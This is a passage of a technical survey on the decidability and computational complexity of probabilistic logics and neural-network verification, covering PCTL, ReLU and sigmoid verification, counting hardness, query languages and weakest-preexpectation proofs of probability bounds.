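Starting from a = 1, the requirements imply that there are individuals with weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These weights add up to 1, so no other individual has positive weight. A real number a ≥ 1 is therefore whole exactly when some individual has weight 1/(a(a+1)), and the logic can express this condition. Since the digits of a real number can encode a set of whole numbers, the logic's quantifiers over reals act as quantifiers over such sets. Every sentence S of second-order arithmetic can therefore be translated into a sentence S′ of the logic, and "if the requirements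 hold, then S′" is valid exactly when S is true. A complete proof system for the logic would produce all the truths of second-order arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

The complexity of validity rises to Π²₁ because of the values that μ_z(B(z, x)) takes as x runs through the domain. In an uncountable domain, these values can form any non-empty set of reals between 0 and 1. A valid formula must be true for every such set, so validity includes a quantifier over sets of reals. In a countable domain, a single real number can encode all the values, so second-order arithmetic suffices.

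Speranski and Grefenshtein show that banning addition and multiplication does not reduce the complexity of validity, even if the logic keeps only equalities between two probabilities and comparisons of a probability with a real variable. Their proof replaces arithmetic with conditions on how events divide into parts. To say that event Y is half as probable as event X, for example, they require two disjoint, equally probable events whose union is as probable as X, with Y as probable as either of them. If the real variables are also removed, validity drops to Π¹₁-complete. This is still too complex for a system with finite proofs, but it is the most that reasonable systems with infinitary rules can handle, so their designers usually leave out quantifiers over the reals.

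A reviewer of *Decidability and expressiveness for first-order logics of probability* doubted that the results matter much in applications, because the proofs make a chosen predicate behave like arithmetic and a specific applied language may contain no predicate that can. The objection is fair for a team with a fixed vocabulary, which can add axioms about what "accepted" and "similar" mean and may end up with something manageable. It is less helpful to anyone who wants one general prover for all vocabularies. Incomplete systems can also be useful. Halpern gives axioms for both logics that capture much everyday reasoning about probability, even though no extension of them can be complete in general.

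### Domains of bounded size

Decidability returns in both logics once a fixed number N limits the size of the domain. For the logic of possible worlds, the decision procedure has four steps, which it repeats for each size up to N:

1. Replace "for all x" with a conjunction that has one clause per individual, and "there is an x" with a disjunction.
2. Group the worlds by the facts that hold in them. One unary predicate and three individuals allow 2³ = 8 patterns of facts.
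3. Treat the probabilities of the patterns as unknown real numbers that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Each μ term becomes a sum of some of them.
4. Decide the resulting sentence, which contains only real numbers, addition, multiplication and comparisons. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for all sentences of this kind.

Over a population, the unknowns are the weights of the individuals, and the procedure goes through the finitely many ways to interpret the predicates.

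The same reduction leads to a usable axiomatisation. Halpern's systems for bounded domains combine first-order logic, the axioms of real arithmetic, the laws of probability and an axiom that limits the domain to N individuals.

That extra axiom can decide whether an inference is valid. Suppose each input on its own keeps the correct label under noise with probability at least 0.99. Does a single draw of noise leave all the labels correct with probability at least 0.97? The formula is

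∀x (μ(Correct(x)) ≥ 0.99) → μ(∀x Correct(x)) ≥ 0.97.

It is valid for domains of at most three inputs, because each input adds at most 0.01 to the probability of an error. The probability that all labels are correct can be as low as 0.96 with four inputs and zero with 100.

A fixed test set meets the size condition, but the procedure soon takes too much computation to run. One predicate on 1,000 images gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰¹. The limit N must also be a specific number, because requiring only that the domain be finite does not restore completeness. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a sound and complete proof system for the first-order formulas that are true in all finite structures (Chodil and Kučera, 2025, *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*). Both of Halpern's logics contain first-order logic, so the theorem applies to them too.

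### PCTL

PCTL, the logic for runs of a Markov chain, has no quantifiers over individuals or real numbers, and its thresholds are fixed fractions. Comparable logics without probabilities are decidable. The modal μ-calculus, one of the most expressive of these, has a complete proof system, and deciding satisfiability for it takes exponential time. Whether PCTL has a complete proof system and whether its satisfiability problem is decidable stayed open for about 30 years.

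Chodil and Kučera (2024) proved in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* that no algorithm can determine whether a PCTL formula has a finite model. If infinite Markov chains also count as models, satisfiability is Σ¹₁-hard and therefore beyond the arithmetical hierarchy. Σ¹₁ problems are those that can be expressed as "there is a set of whole numbers such that" followed by an arithmetical statement. The 2025 paper proves the same hardness for formulas whose only path operators are F ("at some point") and G ("at every point"). Validity is therefore Π¹₁-hard, so PCTL has no complete proof system.

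Infinite models make a real difference. Take the formula

P>0(G(¬bad ∧ P>0(F bad))).

A formula can require a positive probability of running forever without reaching a bad state, while a bad state remains reachable at every point of the run. No finite Markov chain can satisfy this formula. With finitely many states, the probability of reaching a bad state within some fixed number of steps has a positive minimum, and a run that keeps facing at least that risk fails with probability 1. An infinite chain can satisfy the formula because the risk can keep shrinking. If the probability of failure is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the probability of never failing is 1/2.

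An algorithm can find a finite model of a formula, if one exists, by trying one state, then two, and so on. For each number of states, the transition probabilities are finitely many unknown reals, and the algorithm can determine whether some choice of them satisfies the formula. But whether a formula has a finite model is undecidable, so we can't compute in general how many states to try before giving up. It also follows that no complete proof system exists for the formulas that are true in all finite chains.

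#### How probabilities store a counter

Chodil and Kučera prove undecidability by writing PCTL formulas whose models simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test for zero. The construction encodes the counter values in the probabilities with which certain path formulas hold at a state, because the counters have no upper limit and a PCTL formula has only finitely many labels for states.

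Each counter value is a pair of probabilities (v₁, v₂). A fixed pair represents zero, and the operation for adding 1 is

Inc(v₁, v₂) = (λ/(1 − v₁), λv₂/(1 − v₁)),

where λ is a constant below 1/4. The inverse, which subtracts 1, is

Dec(v₁, v₂) = ((v₁ − λ)/v₁, v₂/v₁).

With λ = 14/225 (the 2025 paper prints 14/255, which does not fit the interval it gives) and (1/12, 1/15) for zero, the first three numbers are approximately:

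- 0: (0.0833, 0.0667)
- 1: (0.0679, 0.0045)
- 2: (0.0668, 0.0003)

The pairs crowd together but never coincide, so there is room for every whole number.

The simulation encodes each counter value as a pair of probabilities because PCTL can control only averages over the next states, which is not enough to fix a single probability. If a formula requires the next state to have the value 0.5, two equally likely next states with values 0.4 and 0.6 also satisfy it, and the simulated counter is corrupted. Pairs avoid this problem because those that represent whole numbers can be the corners of a convex region, and no corner is an average of other points in the region. Further parts of the formula keep all the relevant pairs inside the region, so if several next states have a corner as their average, each of them must have exactly that pair.

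Once the formula encodes the counters, it has a model exactly when the machine has an infinite computation that visits a chosen set of instructions infinitely often. Deciding whether a nondeterministic two-counter machine has such a computation is Σ¹₁-hard, so PCTL satisfiability is also Σ¹₁-hard.

#### Fragments that remain decidable

- **Qualitative PCTL** compares probabilities only with 0 and 1. Satisfiability takes exponential time, whether or not the model has to be finite. The formula about shrinking risk belongs to this fragment, so the need for an infinite model does not by itself make a formula undecidable.
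- **Bounded PCTL** contains the formulas whose truth depends only on a limited initial part of each run. A satisfiable formula always has a tree-shaped model of limited size.
- **Certain restricted fragments with F and G** also have a limit on the size of finite models. In some of them every satisfiable formula has a finite model, and the general problem is then decidable too.

For these decidable cases a proof system exists in a crude sense, since the record of the algorithm's run can serve as the proof.

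### Validity and the individual network

All of these theorems concern validity and do not settle how hard it is to model-check a given network. The two problems can differ greatly. For example, the formula about shrinking risk is false on every finite chain, whatever the transition probabilities. Program logics work around incompleteness by taking the truths of arithmetic as given, which gives a weaker guarantee called relative completeness.

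No tool can detect every contradictory PCTL specification before verification, because PCTL satisfiability is undecidable. The check becomes possible in bounded PCTL, where every temporal requirement has a deadline. Suppose one team requires a language model to avoid a forbidden phrase for 50 tokens with probability at least 0.99, while a test scenario assumes that the phrase appears within 50 tokens with probability at least 0.02. Both requirements belong to bounded PCTL, so an algorithm can establish that no system meets both.

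## What can be decided about one given network

What an algorithm can decide about a single trained network depends on the arithmetic needed to describe the network, the property and the input distribution.

### Worst-case claims over all real inputs

For ReLU networks and linear properties, the worst-case question is decidable on all of ℝⁿ. This follows because linear real arithmetic has long been known to be decidable, and it can describe a ReLU unit without a bounded domain, since the unit only compares its input with zero.

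An algorithm can go through every pattern of active and inactive units. Within one pattern, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and linear inequalities describe the region where the pattern occurs. Searching that region for a violation is a linear program, which standard methods can solve even when the variables are unbounded.

The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2), is safe when f(x) ≥ −1. It has two units and so four possible activation patterns. No input activates only the second unit, and the output is never negative while that unit is inactive. When both units are active, f(x) = 4 − x, and solving the linear program gives a violation such as x = 6. The unsafe region is unbounded, but a single point in it is enough to prove that the network violates the specification.

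A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ patterns. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on some networks.

Many nonlinear properties of a ReLU network are also decidable. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) adds a symbol F for the network's function to FO(R), first-order logic over the real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparisons. Tarski's algorithm decides every sentence of this extended logic for a given ReLU network. A sentence may use Euclidean distance, which requires multiplication, or alternate its quantifiers, as in "every rejected input has an accepted input within distance 1".

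### Sigmoid units and Tarski's exponential problem

The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are smooth activation functions defined by exponentials, which Tarski's algorithm does not cover. It has been an open problem since the 1950s whether any algorithm can decide all sentences about the real numbers once the exponential function is added.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units is decidable if and only if Tarski's theory of the real numbers, extended with the exponential function, is decidable. NLReLU is the activation function ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

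In one direction, an algorithm for deciding the theory of real arithmetic extended with the exponential function would also verify networks, because y = σ(x) can be rewritten as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and tanh and NLReLU have similar replacements.

The converse is harder, because a network can multiply its values only by constants, while Tarski's theory can multiply any two variables. The proof recovers the logarithm from the activation functions. For 0 < x < 1,

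σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

Since σ⁻¹(x) is ln x − ln(1 − x), 2·tanh⁻¹(x) is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), and NLReLU(x) is ln(1 + x), the combination σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) equals ln x for 0 < x < 1. A verification query can express σ⁻¹(x) as a number y with σ(y) = x, and tanh⁻¹(x) in the same way. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is ln x. Logarithms then give multiplication, because c = ab for positive numbers exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c. They also give the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that deciding the theory with this restricted exponential is enough to decide the theory with the full exponential.

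The theorem leaves open whether verification of these networks is decidable. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the extended theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true. The converse direction depends on NLReLU, so an algorithm might exist for networks with only sigmoid and tanh units even if Tarski's problem had a negative answer. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

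If every input lies between 0 and 1, we can decide whether a sigmoid network's output can reach a given value to within a tolerance ε. This problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

### Settling a threshold with intervals

An algorithm can compute the exact probability that a ReLU network satisfies a linear property if the network's weights are rational and its inputs are uniformly distributed over a box with rational corners. The safe inputs form finitely many polytopes with rational corners, so the probability is a ratio of rational volumes, and the algorithm can compare it with any threshold. For example, if x is uniform on [−10, 10], the network in the running example fails exactly on (5, 10], which has probability 1/4.

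Under a normal distribution, the probability is an integral with no such formula, so an algorithm has to work with bounds. Suppose a procedure such as branch and bound produces intervals [l₁, u₁], [l₂, u₂], … that are guaranteed to contain the unknown probability p, and their widths shrink to zero. To test whether p ≥ t, the algorithm answers "yes" once some lower bound is at least t, and "no" once some upper bound is below t.

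This test halts whenever p ≠ t, because once the interval containing p is narrower than the distance between p and t, it lies entirely above or entirely below t. The running network is safe with probability about 1 − 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ under the standard normal distribution, so for the threshold 1 − 10⁻⁶, an interval narrower than 7 × 10⁻⁷ is always narrow enough.

If the true probability p equals the threshold t, every sound interval contains t, and the test may never halt. Consider the one-unit network f(x) = x with a standard normal input and the claim that f(x) ≥ 0 with probability at least 1/2. The probability is exactly 1/2, so the claim is true, but lower bounds such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 never establish it. A better stopping rule would not help, because any finite list of such intervals is also consistent with a probability slightly below 1/2, which would make the claim false. Symmetry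 proves the claim in this example, but that argument uses the network itself and not only the intervals.

The test always halts if it is given a tolerance δ > 0. The algorithm runs until the interval containing p is narrower than δ. If the upper end is below t, it reports p < t. Otherwise the lower end is above t − δ, and it reports p ≥ t − δ. Someone who needs p ≥ 0.999 can therefore set t = 0.9991 and δ = 0.0001, but the algorithm may then reject a network whose true probability is between 0.999 and 0.9991.

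The argument also assumes that the widths shrink to zero. With numerical bounds, an input exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe stays undecided however small the cells are, so the boundary must have probability zero. This fails for g(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1, which is zero everywhere. The property g(x) ≥ 0 always holds, but rounded bounds on σ give a range around zero on every cell, so the undecided mass remains 1.

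If a network has only sigmoid or tanh units, then for a property g(x) ≥ 0, g is an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point). Unless g is zero everywhere, its zeros therefore have probability zero under any distribution with a density. If the inputs are also normally distributed, the intervals around p, the probability that the property holds, narrow to p, and the test can decide whether p is above or below any threshold other than p itself. No known algorithm can settle the worst-case question, whether the property holds for every input, for all these networks.

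### When the threshold is exactly 1

When the required probability is exactly 1, a probabilistic specification can be equivalent to a worst-case one. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every input has positive probability, so a property holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds for every input.

Testing the inputs in order eventually finds any violation. If there is none, k tests show that the probability is at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty successful tests therefore certify a probability of at least 0.999999, but with infinitely many inputs, no finite number of tests certifies a probability of 1. That requires a proof that covers all the inputs at once. If the set of inputs is finite, testing every input is enough.

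If a discrete distribution gives every input positive probability, as a distribution over all finite texts can, then a property holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds for every input. So when it is undecidable whether the property holds for every input, as it can be for sequence models, it is also undecidable whether it holds with probability exactly 1.

The same result holds for continuous inputs under mild conditions. Suppose g is continuous and the input is normally distributed. If g(x) < 0 at one point, then g is negative throughout a small region around it, and that region has positive probability. So g(x) ≥ 0 holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds for every real input. This equivalence can fail for strict inequalities. For example, |x| > 0 holds with probability 1 but is false at x = 0.

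### The cost of an exact count

The interval test guarantees an answer when p ≠ t, but there is no limit on how long it takes. The time needed for an exact answer can be expected to grow very quickly with the size of the network. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting violations is at least as hard as determining whether there are any, since the count is zero only when there are none.

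The number of inputs is finite only if the inputs have finite precision. Marzari and colleagues assume as many decimal digits as a machine can represent. Their example network has two inputs between 0 and 1, each with two decimal digits, which gives 101² = 10,201 combinations. The network violates the property on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

The assumption they call harmless in practice is mostly harmless for an evenly spaced grid, but floating-point numbers are much denser near zero. About 99% of the single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 are below 1/2. If each counts equally, a network that fails on exactly the inputs below 1/2 has a violation rate of 99%, although its failure probability under the uniform distribution is 50%. A violation rate is a probability only under the distribution that gives every counted input the same weight.

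The hardness arises because a network can evaluate a logical formula. *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) turns any formula made of clauses into a ReLU network with three hidden layers and one input per variable. When every input is 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Counting the combinations of 0s and 1s that give output 1 therefore means counting the assignments that satisfy the formula, which is the standard #P-complete problem.

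Comparing a probability with a threshold is hard for the same network. If each input is an independent fair coin flip, the probability of output 1 exceeds 1/2 exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. Deciding whether this holds is complete for PP, the class of yes/no problems whose answer is "yes" when more than half of a set of possible computations accept. PP contains NP, so an efficient algorithm for this comparison would solve every NP problem efficiently.

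*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that very narrow networks are already this hard. The networks have a single real input and three units in each hidden layer, and their depth grows with the formula. The input encodes an assignment in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network processes the digits one at a time and outputs 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Counting how many of the 2ⁿ encoded assignments to n variables produce an output of 0 is #P-complete, and deciding whether more than half of them do is PP-complete.

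The preprint is dated 6 October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. It builds the network from a formula whose clauses have at most three parts. In 2021, Shyan Akmal and Ryan Williams found a polynomial-time algorithm for the majority question on such formulas, so a reduction from these formulas alone could not prove PP-hardness unless PP equaled P. But the part of the network that handles a clause reads all n digits, so it works equally well for clauses of any length, and with long clauses the majority question is PP-complete. The result for encodings is therefore well supported.

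It does not cover a uniform input on [0, 1], under which the 2ⁿ encodings together have probability zero. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the two results extend to all inputs in [0, 1]. They do prove that, for that interval, deciding whether any input gives output 0 is NP-complete with four units per layer.

### The cost of approximating an integral

An approximate probability is often enough, and random sampling can provide one. Its typical error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. Feischl and colleagues prove that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm does substantially better than sampling on all ReLU networks, even if it can read all the weights. SETH is the widely believed but unproved hypothesis that, as the permitted clause length grows, no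 algorithm for satisfiability remains substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables.

The proof uses the network that evaluates a formula, now with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1.

1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 everywhere. Each input point is close to some corner of the cube, the assignment at that corner makes a clause false, and the network is designed to output 0 in that case.
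2. If an assignment does satisfy the formula, the output is 1 on a small cube at the corresponding corner. The sides of this cube can be almost 1/2, so the integral is at least about q = 2⁻ⁿ.
3. An integration algorithm that can tell q from 0 therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

Suppose an algorithm with running time N has an error of at most about N^(−γ) times the root mean square of the network's output. Sampling has γ = 1/2, apart from slowly growing factors. Since the output lies between 0 and 1, its root mean square is at most √q, where q is the integral. To tell q from 0, the algorithm needs √q·N^(−γ) to be smaller than q, which for q around 2^(−n) means N must be around 2^(n/(2γ)). Sampling therefore takes time around 2ⁿ, no better than trying every assignment. An algorithm with γ = 1 would take only about 2^(n/2), which would contradict SETH.

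The same reasoning applies to probabilities. The probability that the output is at least 1/2 is zero if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least about 2⁻ⁿ if it is satisfiable.

The bound holds even for networks with a single input, provided their depth can grow. It does not apply to networks with one hidden layer, such as the running network. Feischl and colleagues show how to integrate such networks efficiently. The bound also concerns guarantees for a whole class of networks, so a network trained on real data may be much easier than one built from a formula. It is still an open question which useful classes of networks allow faster methods.

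A rational probability or integral can also be too long to write down, even if it is computable in principle. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies the mean squared difference between two networks on uniform inputs. For some networks with one input and a description of length proportional to n log n, the exact value is a fraction whose denominator has on the order of 2ⁿ binary digits. This size is plausible because a short description can generate 2ⁿ different denominators, and the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to M has about 1.44·M binary digits.

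Myrisiotis also classifies the problem of deciding whether the mean squared difference reaches a threshold. Even with one input and one of the two networks equal to zero, this problem is as hard as comparing a threshold with a sum of exponentially many fractions with different denominators. For normally distributed inputs, Myrisiotis proves a lower bound on the difficulty of an exact threshold problem but no upper bound, so the case of equality is unresolved there too. These results come from a long, single-author preprint and need independent checking. The interval argument and the hardness results for formula networks do not depend on them.

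### Query languages and the integral

A query language lets a user ask many questions about a network without writing a new program for each. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) describes querying as the database counterpart of model checking. The two main languages differ in their access to the network.

FO(R) with the symbol F treats the network as a black box. It can use the network's output on any input and quantify over all real numbers, but it cannot refer to weights or units. For a function of three inputs, the formula

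∀b′ |F(a, b, c) − F(a, b′, c)| < ε

is true if changing the second input never changes the output by ε or more. Another formula can define the smallest change to a rejected loan application that would lead to its approval.

For any particular ReLU network, an algorithm can compute the integral of F from 0 to 1 and check whether it is zero. However, Grohe and colleagues prove that no single formula in the black-box language can express this condition for all networks. From two finite sets of points, they construct a function with an upward tooth at each point of one set and a downward tooth at each point of the other. All the teeth have the same area, so the integral is zero exactly when the sets have equally many points. A formula expressing that the integral is zero would therefore give a formula expressing that the two sets have equal size, which is impossible in first-order logic over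 the real numbers.

FO(SUM), the white-box language, treats the network as a graph with numbers on its edges and units. Its quantifiers range over units, and it can sum numerical terms over any set of units that a formula defines. It resembles the database query language SQL.

For one input and one hidden layer, the integral takes only a few steps to compute. A unit with weight w ≠ 0 and bias b can bend the graph only at x = −b/w. In the running example, the graph bends at 0 and 2. The graph is straight between neighbouring bends, so the integral over each piece is its width times the average of its two endpoint values. From 0 to 5, the graph joins (0, 0), (2, 2) and (5, −1), so the pieces contribute 2 and 1.5, and the integral is 3.5. Grohe and colleagues extend this method to any fixed number of inputs and layers, with a box as the domain.

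Probabilities for one uniformly distributed input can be computed in the same way. The formula computes where each straight piece crosses the safety threshold, then adds up the lengths of the safe intervals. If x is uniform on [0, 10], the piece from (2, 2) to (10, −6) crosses −1 at x = 5, so the example network is safe with probability 1/2. Normal distributions are harder to handle because FO(SUM) has only the four basic arithmetic operations and no exponential function.

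If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, FO(SUM) can also express every query that is expressible in the black-box language using only linear arithmetic. Without a limit on the number of layers, it cannot express F(0) = 0, because it has no recursion and a formula can evaluate only a fixed number of layers. Grohe's overview describes IFP(SUM), an extension with recursion.

Evaluating a fixed FO(SUM) formula takes time polynomial in the size of the network. Integrating over a box therefore takes polynomial time when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. This is consistent with the lower bounds of Feischl and colleagues, because their hard networks need a growing number of inputs or layers, and each increase requires a longer FO(SUM) formula.

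## Proving a probability bound in a program logic or proof assistant

A network usually runs inside a larger program, which may call it repeatedly until it gets an acceptable answer. If the program has a loop with no fixed limit, or a variable that can take infinitely many values, no algorithm can check every case individually. A written proof can still cover them all, because an argument about one pass through the loop applies to every pass.

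Consider a program that queries a classifier. Each query returns the right answer with probability 0.90 and a wrong one with probability 0.01. In the remaining 9% of cases the classifier abstains, and the program tries again with a new image. The variable r is 0 while there is no answer, 1 after a right answer and 2 after a wrong one:

```
r := 0;
while (r = 0) {
  r := 1 with probability 0.90,
       2 with probability 0.01,
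       0 with probability 0.09
}
```

The real program can't distinguish r = 1 from r = 2, so only the proof uses the difference. The aim is to bound the probability that the final answer is wrong.

### The weakest-preexpectation calculus

The weakest-preexpectation calculus works backwards through a program to find the average value a quantity will have at the end. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) sets out the version described here. An expectation is a function that assigns a non-negative number, or infinity, to each state of the program. Despite its name, it is the quantity to be averaged, not the average. For a program C and an expectation f, the weakest preexpectation wp[C](f) gives, for each starting state, the expected value of f when C ends, with runs that never end contributing zero.

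To get the probability of an event A, take f = [A], which is 1 in states where A holds and 0 elsewhere. There is one rule for each kind of statement:

| Program | Weakest preexpectation of f |
|---|---|
| skip (do nothing) | f |
| x := e | f with e in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | wp[C₁](wp[C₂](f)) |
| if (B) {C₁} else {C₂} | [B]·wp[C₁](f) + [¬B]·wp[C₂](f) |
| {C₁} with probability p, otherwise {C₂} | p·wp[C₁](f) + (1 − p)·wp[C₂](f) |
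| while (B) {C} | the least X with X = [¬B]·f + [B]·wp[C](X) |

Suppose a program adds 5 to b with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets b to 10. The expected final value of b is 4/5·(b + 5) + 1/5·10 = 4b/5 + 6. This kind of calculation is mechanical for any program without loops.

The loop rule is harder to use because X appears on both sides. We write Φ(X) for the right-hand side, [¬B]·f + [B]·wp[C](X). If X is a guess at the value of the loop, Φ(X) is the value from computing one iteration exactly and using the guess for the rest. The true value is the least solution of X = Φ(X), which may have other solutions.

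Applying Φ repeatedly, starting from X = 0, gives values that approach the true value from below. In the example, the probability of a wrong answer is 0.01 within one query, 0.0109 within two and 0.010981 within three. No number of these iterations gives an upper bound by itself.

### A loop invariant for the bound 1/91

Park induction, named after David Park, gives upper bounds without taking a limit. If an expectation I satisfies Φ(I) ≤ I in every state, then wp[while (B) {C}](f) ≤ I. Such an I is a loop invariant, and checking it requires analyzing only one iteration of the loop.

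In the example, f = [r = 2]. Let x be the probability of a wrong final answer when r = 0. A query gives a wrong answer with probability 0.01 and leads back to r = 0 with probability 0.09, which suggests x = 0.01 + 0.09x, or x = 0.01/0.91 = 1/91. This calculation only gives a candidate bound, and the proof is by Park induction.

1. Let I = [r = 2] + [r = 0]/91. It is 1 after a wrong answer, 0 after a right one and 1/91 before any answer.
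2. If r is 1 or 2, the loop has stopped, so Φ(I) = [r = 2] = I.
3. If r = 0, then Φ(I) = 0.90·0 + 0.01·1 + 0.09·(1/91). This is (0.91 + 0.09)/91 = 1/91, which is again I.
4. Φ(I) ≤ I therefore holds in every state, and the probability of a wrong final answer from r = 0 is at most 1/91, or about 1.1%.

A program with three states doesn't really need this machinery. If the program also counts its queries, it has infinitely many states, but the proof stays the same because *I* doesn't depend on the counter.

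The proof also works if the classifier's probabilities are not known exactly. If the classifier answers a query correctly with probability c and incorrectly with probability w, step 3 requires w + (1 − c − w)/91 ≤ 1/91, which simplifies to 90w ≤ c. These probabilities may change from query to query and depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as a right answer is always at least 90 times as likely as a wrong one.

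This condition can easily fail in practice. Suppose the classifier is always right on 90% of images, and on the other 10% each query returns a wrong answer with probability 0.1 and otherwise abstains. The first query is then right with probability 0.90 and wrong with probability 0.01, as before. But if the program retries the same image after an abstention, every image in that 10% eventually gets a wrong answer, and the final error rate is 10%. After the first abstention c is zero, so 90w ≤ c is false, but an engineer who measures only first queries would not notice.

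### Why lower bounds need further conditions

The upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer doesn't establish that a right answer is likely, because a program that runs forever satisfies the bound without giving any answer.

The condition I ≤ Φ(I) is not enough to prove the lower bound I ≤ wp[while (B) {C}](f). For the loop while (true) {skip}, Φ(X) = X, so the constant I = 1 satisfies this condition, but the weakest preexpectation is 0 because the loop never ends.

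Termination with probability 1 doesn't fully solve the problem. Hark and colleagues give a loop that runs while a ≠ 0. Each pass sets a to 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise adds 1 to b. It also adds 1 to a counter k in both cases. If the loop starts with a ≠ 0, the expected final value of b is its starting value plus 1, written b + 1. The larger expression b + 1 + 2ᵏ also satisfies the check, because half of 2ᵏ⁺¹ is 2ᵏ. The extra term doubles on every pass while the chance that the loop is still running halves, so the term's average doesn't shrink, even though it is never part of b's final value.

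Their theorem makes the rule sound under additional conditions. The loop body must terminate with probability 1, f and I must be finite, and one of the following must hold:

- For each starting state there is a fixed limit on the number of passes, and applying Φ to I any number of times gives finite values.
- The expected number of passes is finite, I equals f wherever the loop has stopped, Φ(I) is finite, and the expected change in I during one pass stays below a constant.
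- f and I are bounded, and the loop terminates with probability 1.

The theorem comes from the optional stopping theorem, a result about the expected value of a random process when it stops. The extra term 2ᵏ violates the second condition because its expected change has no upper limit.

The third condition is the useful one for probabilities, and it has a short proof. Let f and I lie between 0 and 1, and suppose I ≤ Φ(I). Then 1 − I satisfies the check for an upper bound on the expected value of 1 − f, so that expected value is at most 1 − I. Since the loop terminates with probability 1, the expected values of f and 1 − f add up to 1, so the expected value of f is at least I.

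In the example, the probability of more than k queries is 0.09ᵏ, which tends to 0, so the loop terminates with probability 1. Let J = [r = 1] + [r = 0]·90/91. Starting from r = 0, the expected value of J after one pass is 0.90 + 0.09·90/91 = 90/91, so J passes the check. The final answer is right with probability at least 90/91, and the upper bound of 1/91 on the probability of a wrong answer is exact.

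### How hard these questions are in general

No algorithm can answer such questions for every program. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, place these questions in the arithmetical hierarchy. The class Σ⁰ₙ contains the problems that can be stated with n alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is", in front of a condition that an algorithm can check. For Π⁰ₙ, the quantifiers start with "for all". Σ⁰₁ is the class of semi-decidable problems.

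Let E be the expected outcome of a program on one input, and q a rational number. The theorems cover E > q, E < q and E = q, and the classes for E ≤ q and E ≥ q follow by negating the first two.

| Claim | Complete for |
|---|---|
| E > q | Σ⁰₁ |
| E ≤ q | Π⁰₁ |
| E < q | Σ⁰₂ |
| E ≥ q, or E = q | Π⁰₂ |
| terminates with probability 1, on one input or on every input | Π⁰₂ |
| finite expected running time on one input | Σ⁰₂ |
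| finite expected running time on every input | Π⁰₃ |

If E > q, a search can confirm it. The search runs every branch of the program for one step, then two, and so on, adding up the outcomes of the branches that have ended until the sum exceeds q. A search can refute E ≤ q but cannot, in general, confirm it.

Kaminski and Katoen show that E > q is undecidable by turning any ordinary program Q into a probabilistic one. With probability 1/2, the new program sets v to 1 and stops. Otherwise it runs Q and then sets v to 1. The expected value E of v is 1 if Q halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so an algorithm that could decide whether E > 1/2 would solve the halting problem.

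Termination with probability 1 is even harder. Another program picks a whole number i by repeated coin flips, so that every number has positive probability, and then runs Q on the i-th possible input. It terminates with probability 1 exactly when Q halts on every input. Because of the random choice, the probability that a single run terminates depends on whether Q halts on each of infinitely many inputs. This explains why checking termination with probability 1 for all inputs of the probabilistic program is no harder than checking it for one.

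A search can establish a lower bound for one starting state by adding up the probabilities of finitely many finished runs. Induction proves a lower bound for every starting state at once, but the rule needs extra conditions because a candidate invariant can assign value to runs that never finish.

When a program is known to terminate with probability 1, the search also gives upper bounds on probabilities, because the total probability of the unfinished runs falls toward zero as the search continues. In the example, only about 6 × 10⁻⁶ of the probability is undecided after five queries. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it terminates with probability 1, so a person may have to find the termination argument for a particular loop.

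### Probabilistic Hoare logic

Hoare logic, introduced by Tony Hoare in 1969, proves statements of the form {Φ} C {Ψ}, which mean that if Φ is true before C runs, Ψ is true afterwards. There are two probabilistic versions. The expectation-based version replaces Φ and Ψ with numerical functions, and {g} C {f} means that the expected value of f afterwards is at least the expected value of g before. This is the preexpectation calculus in different notation.

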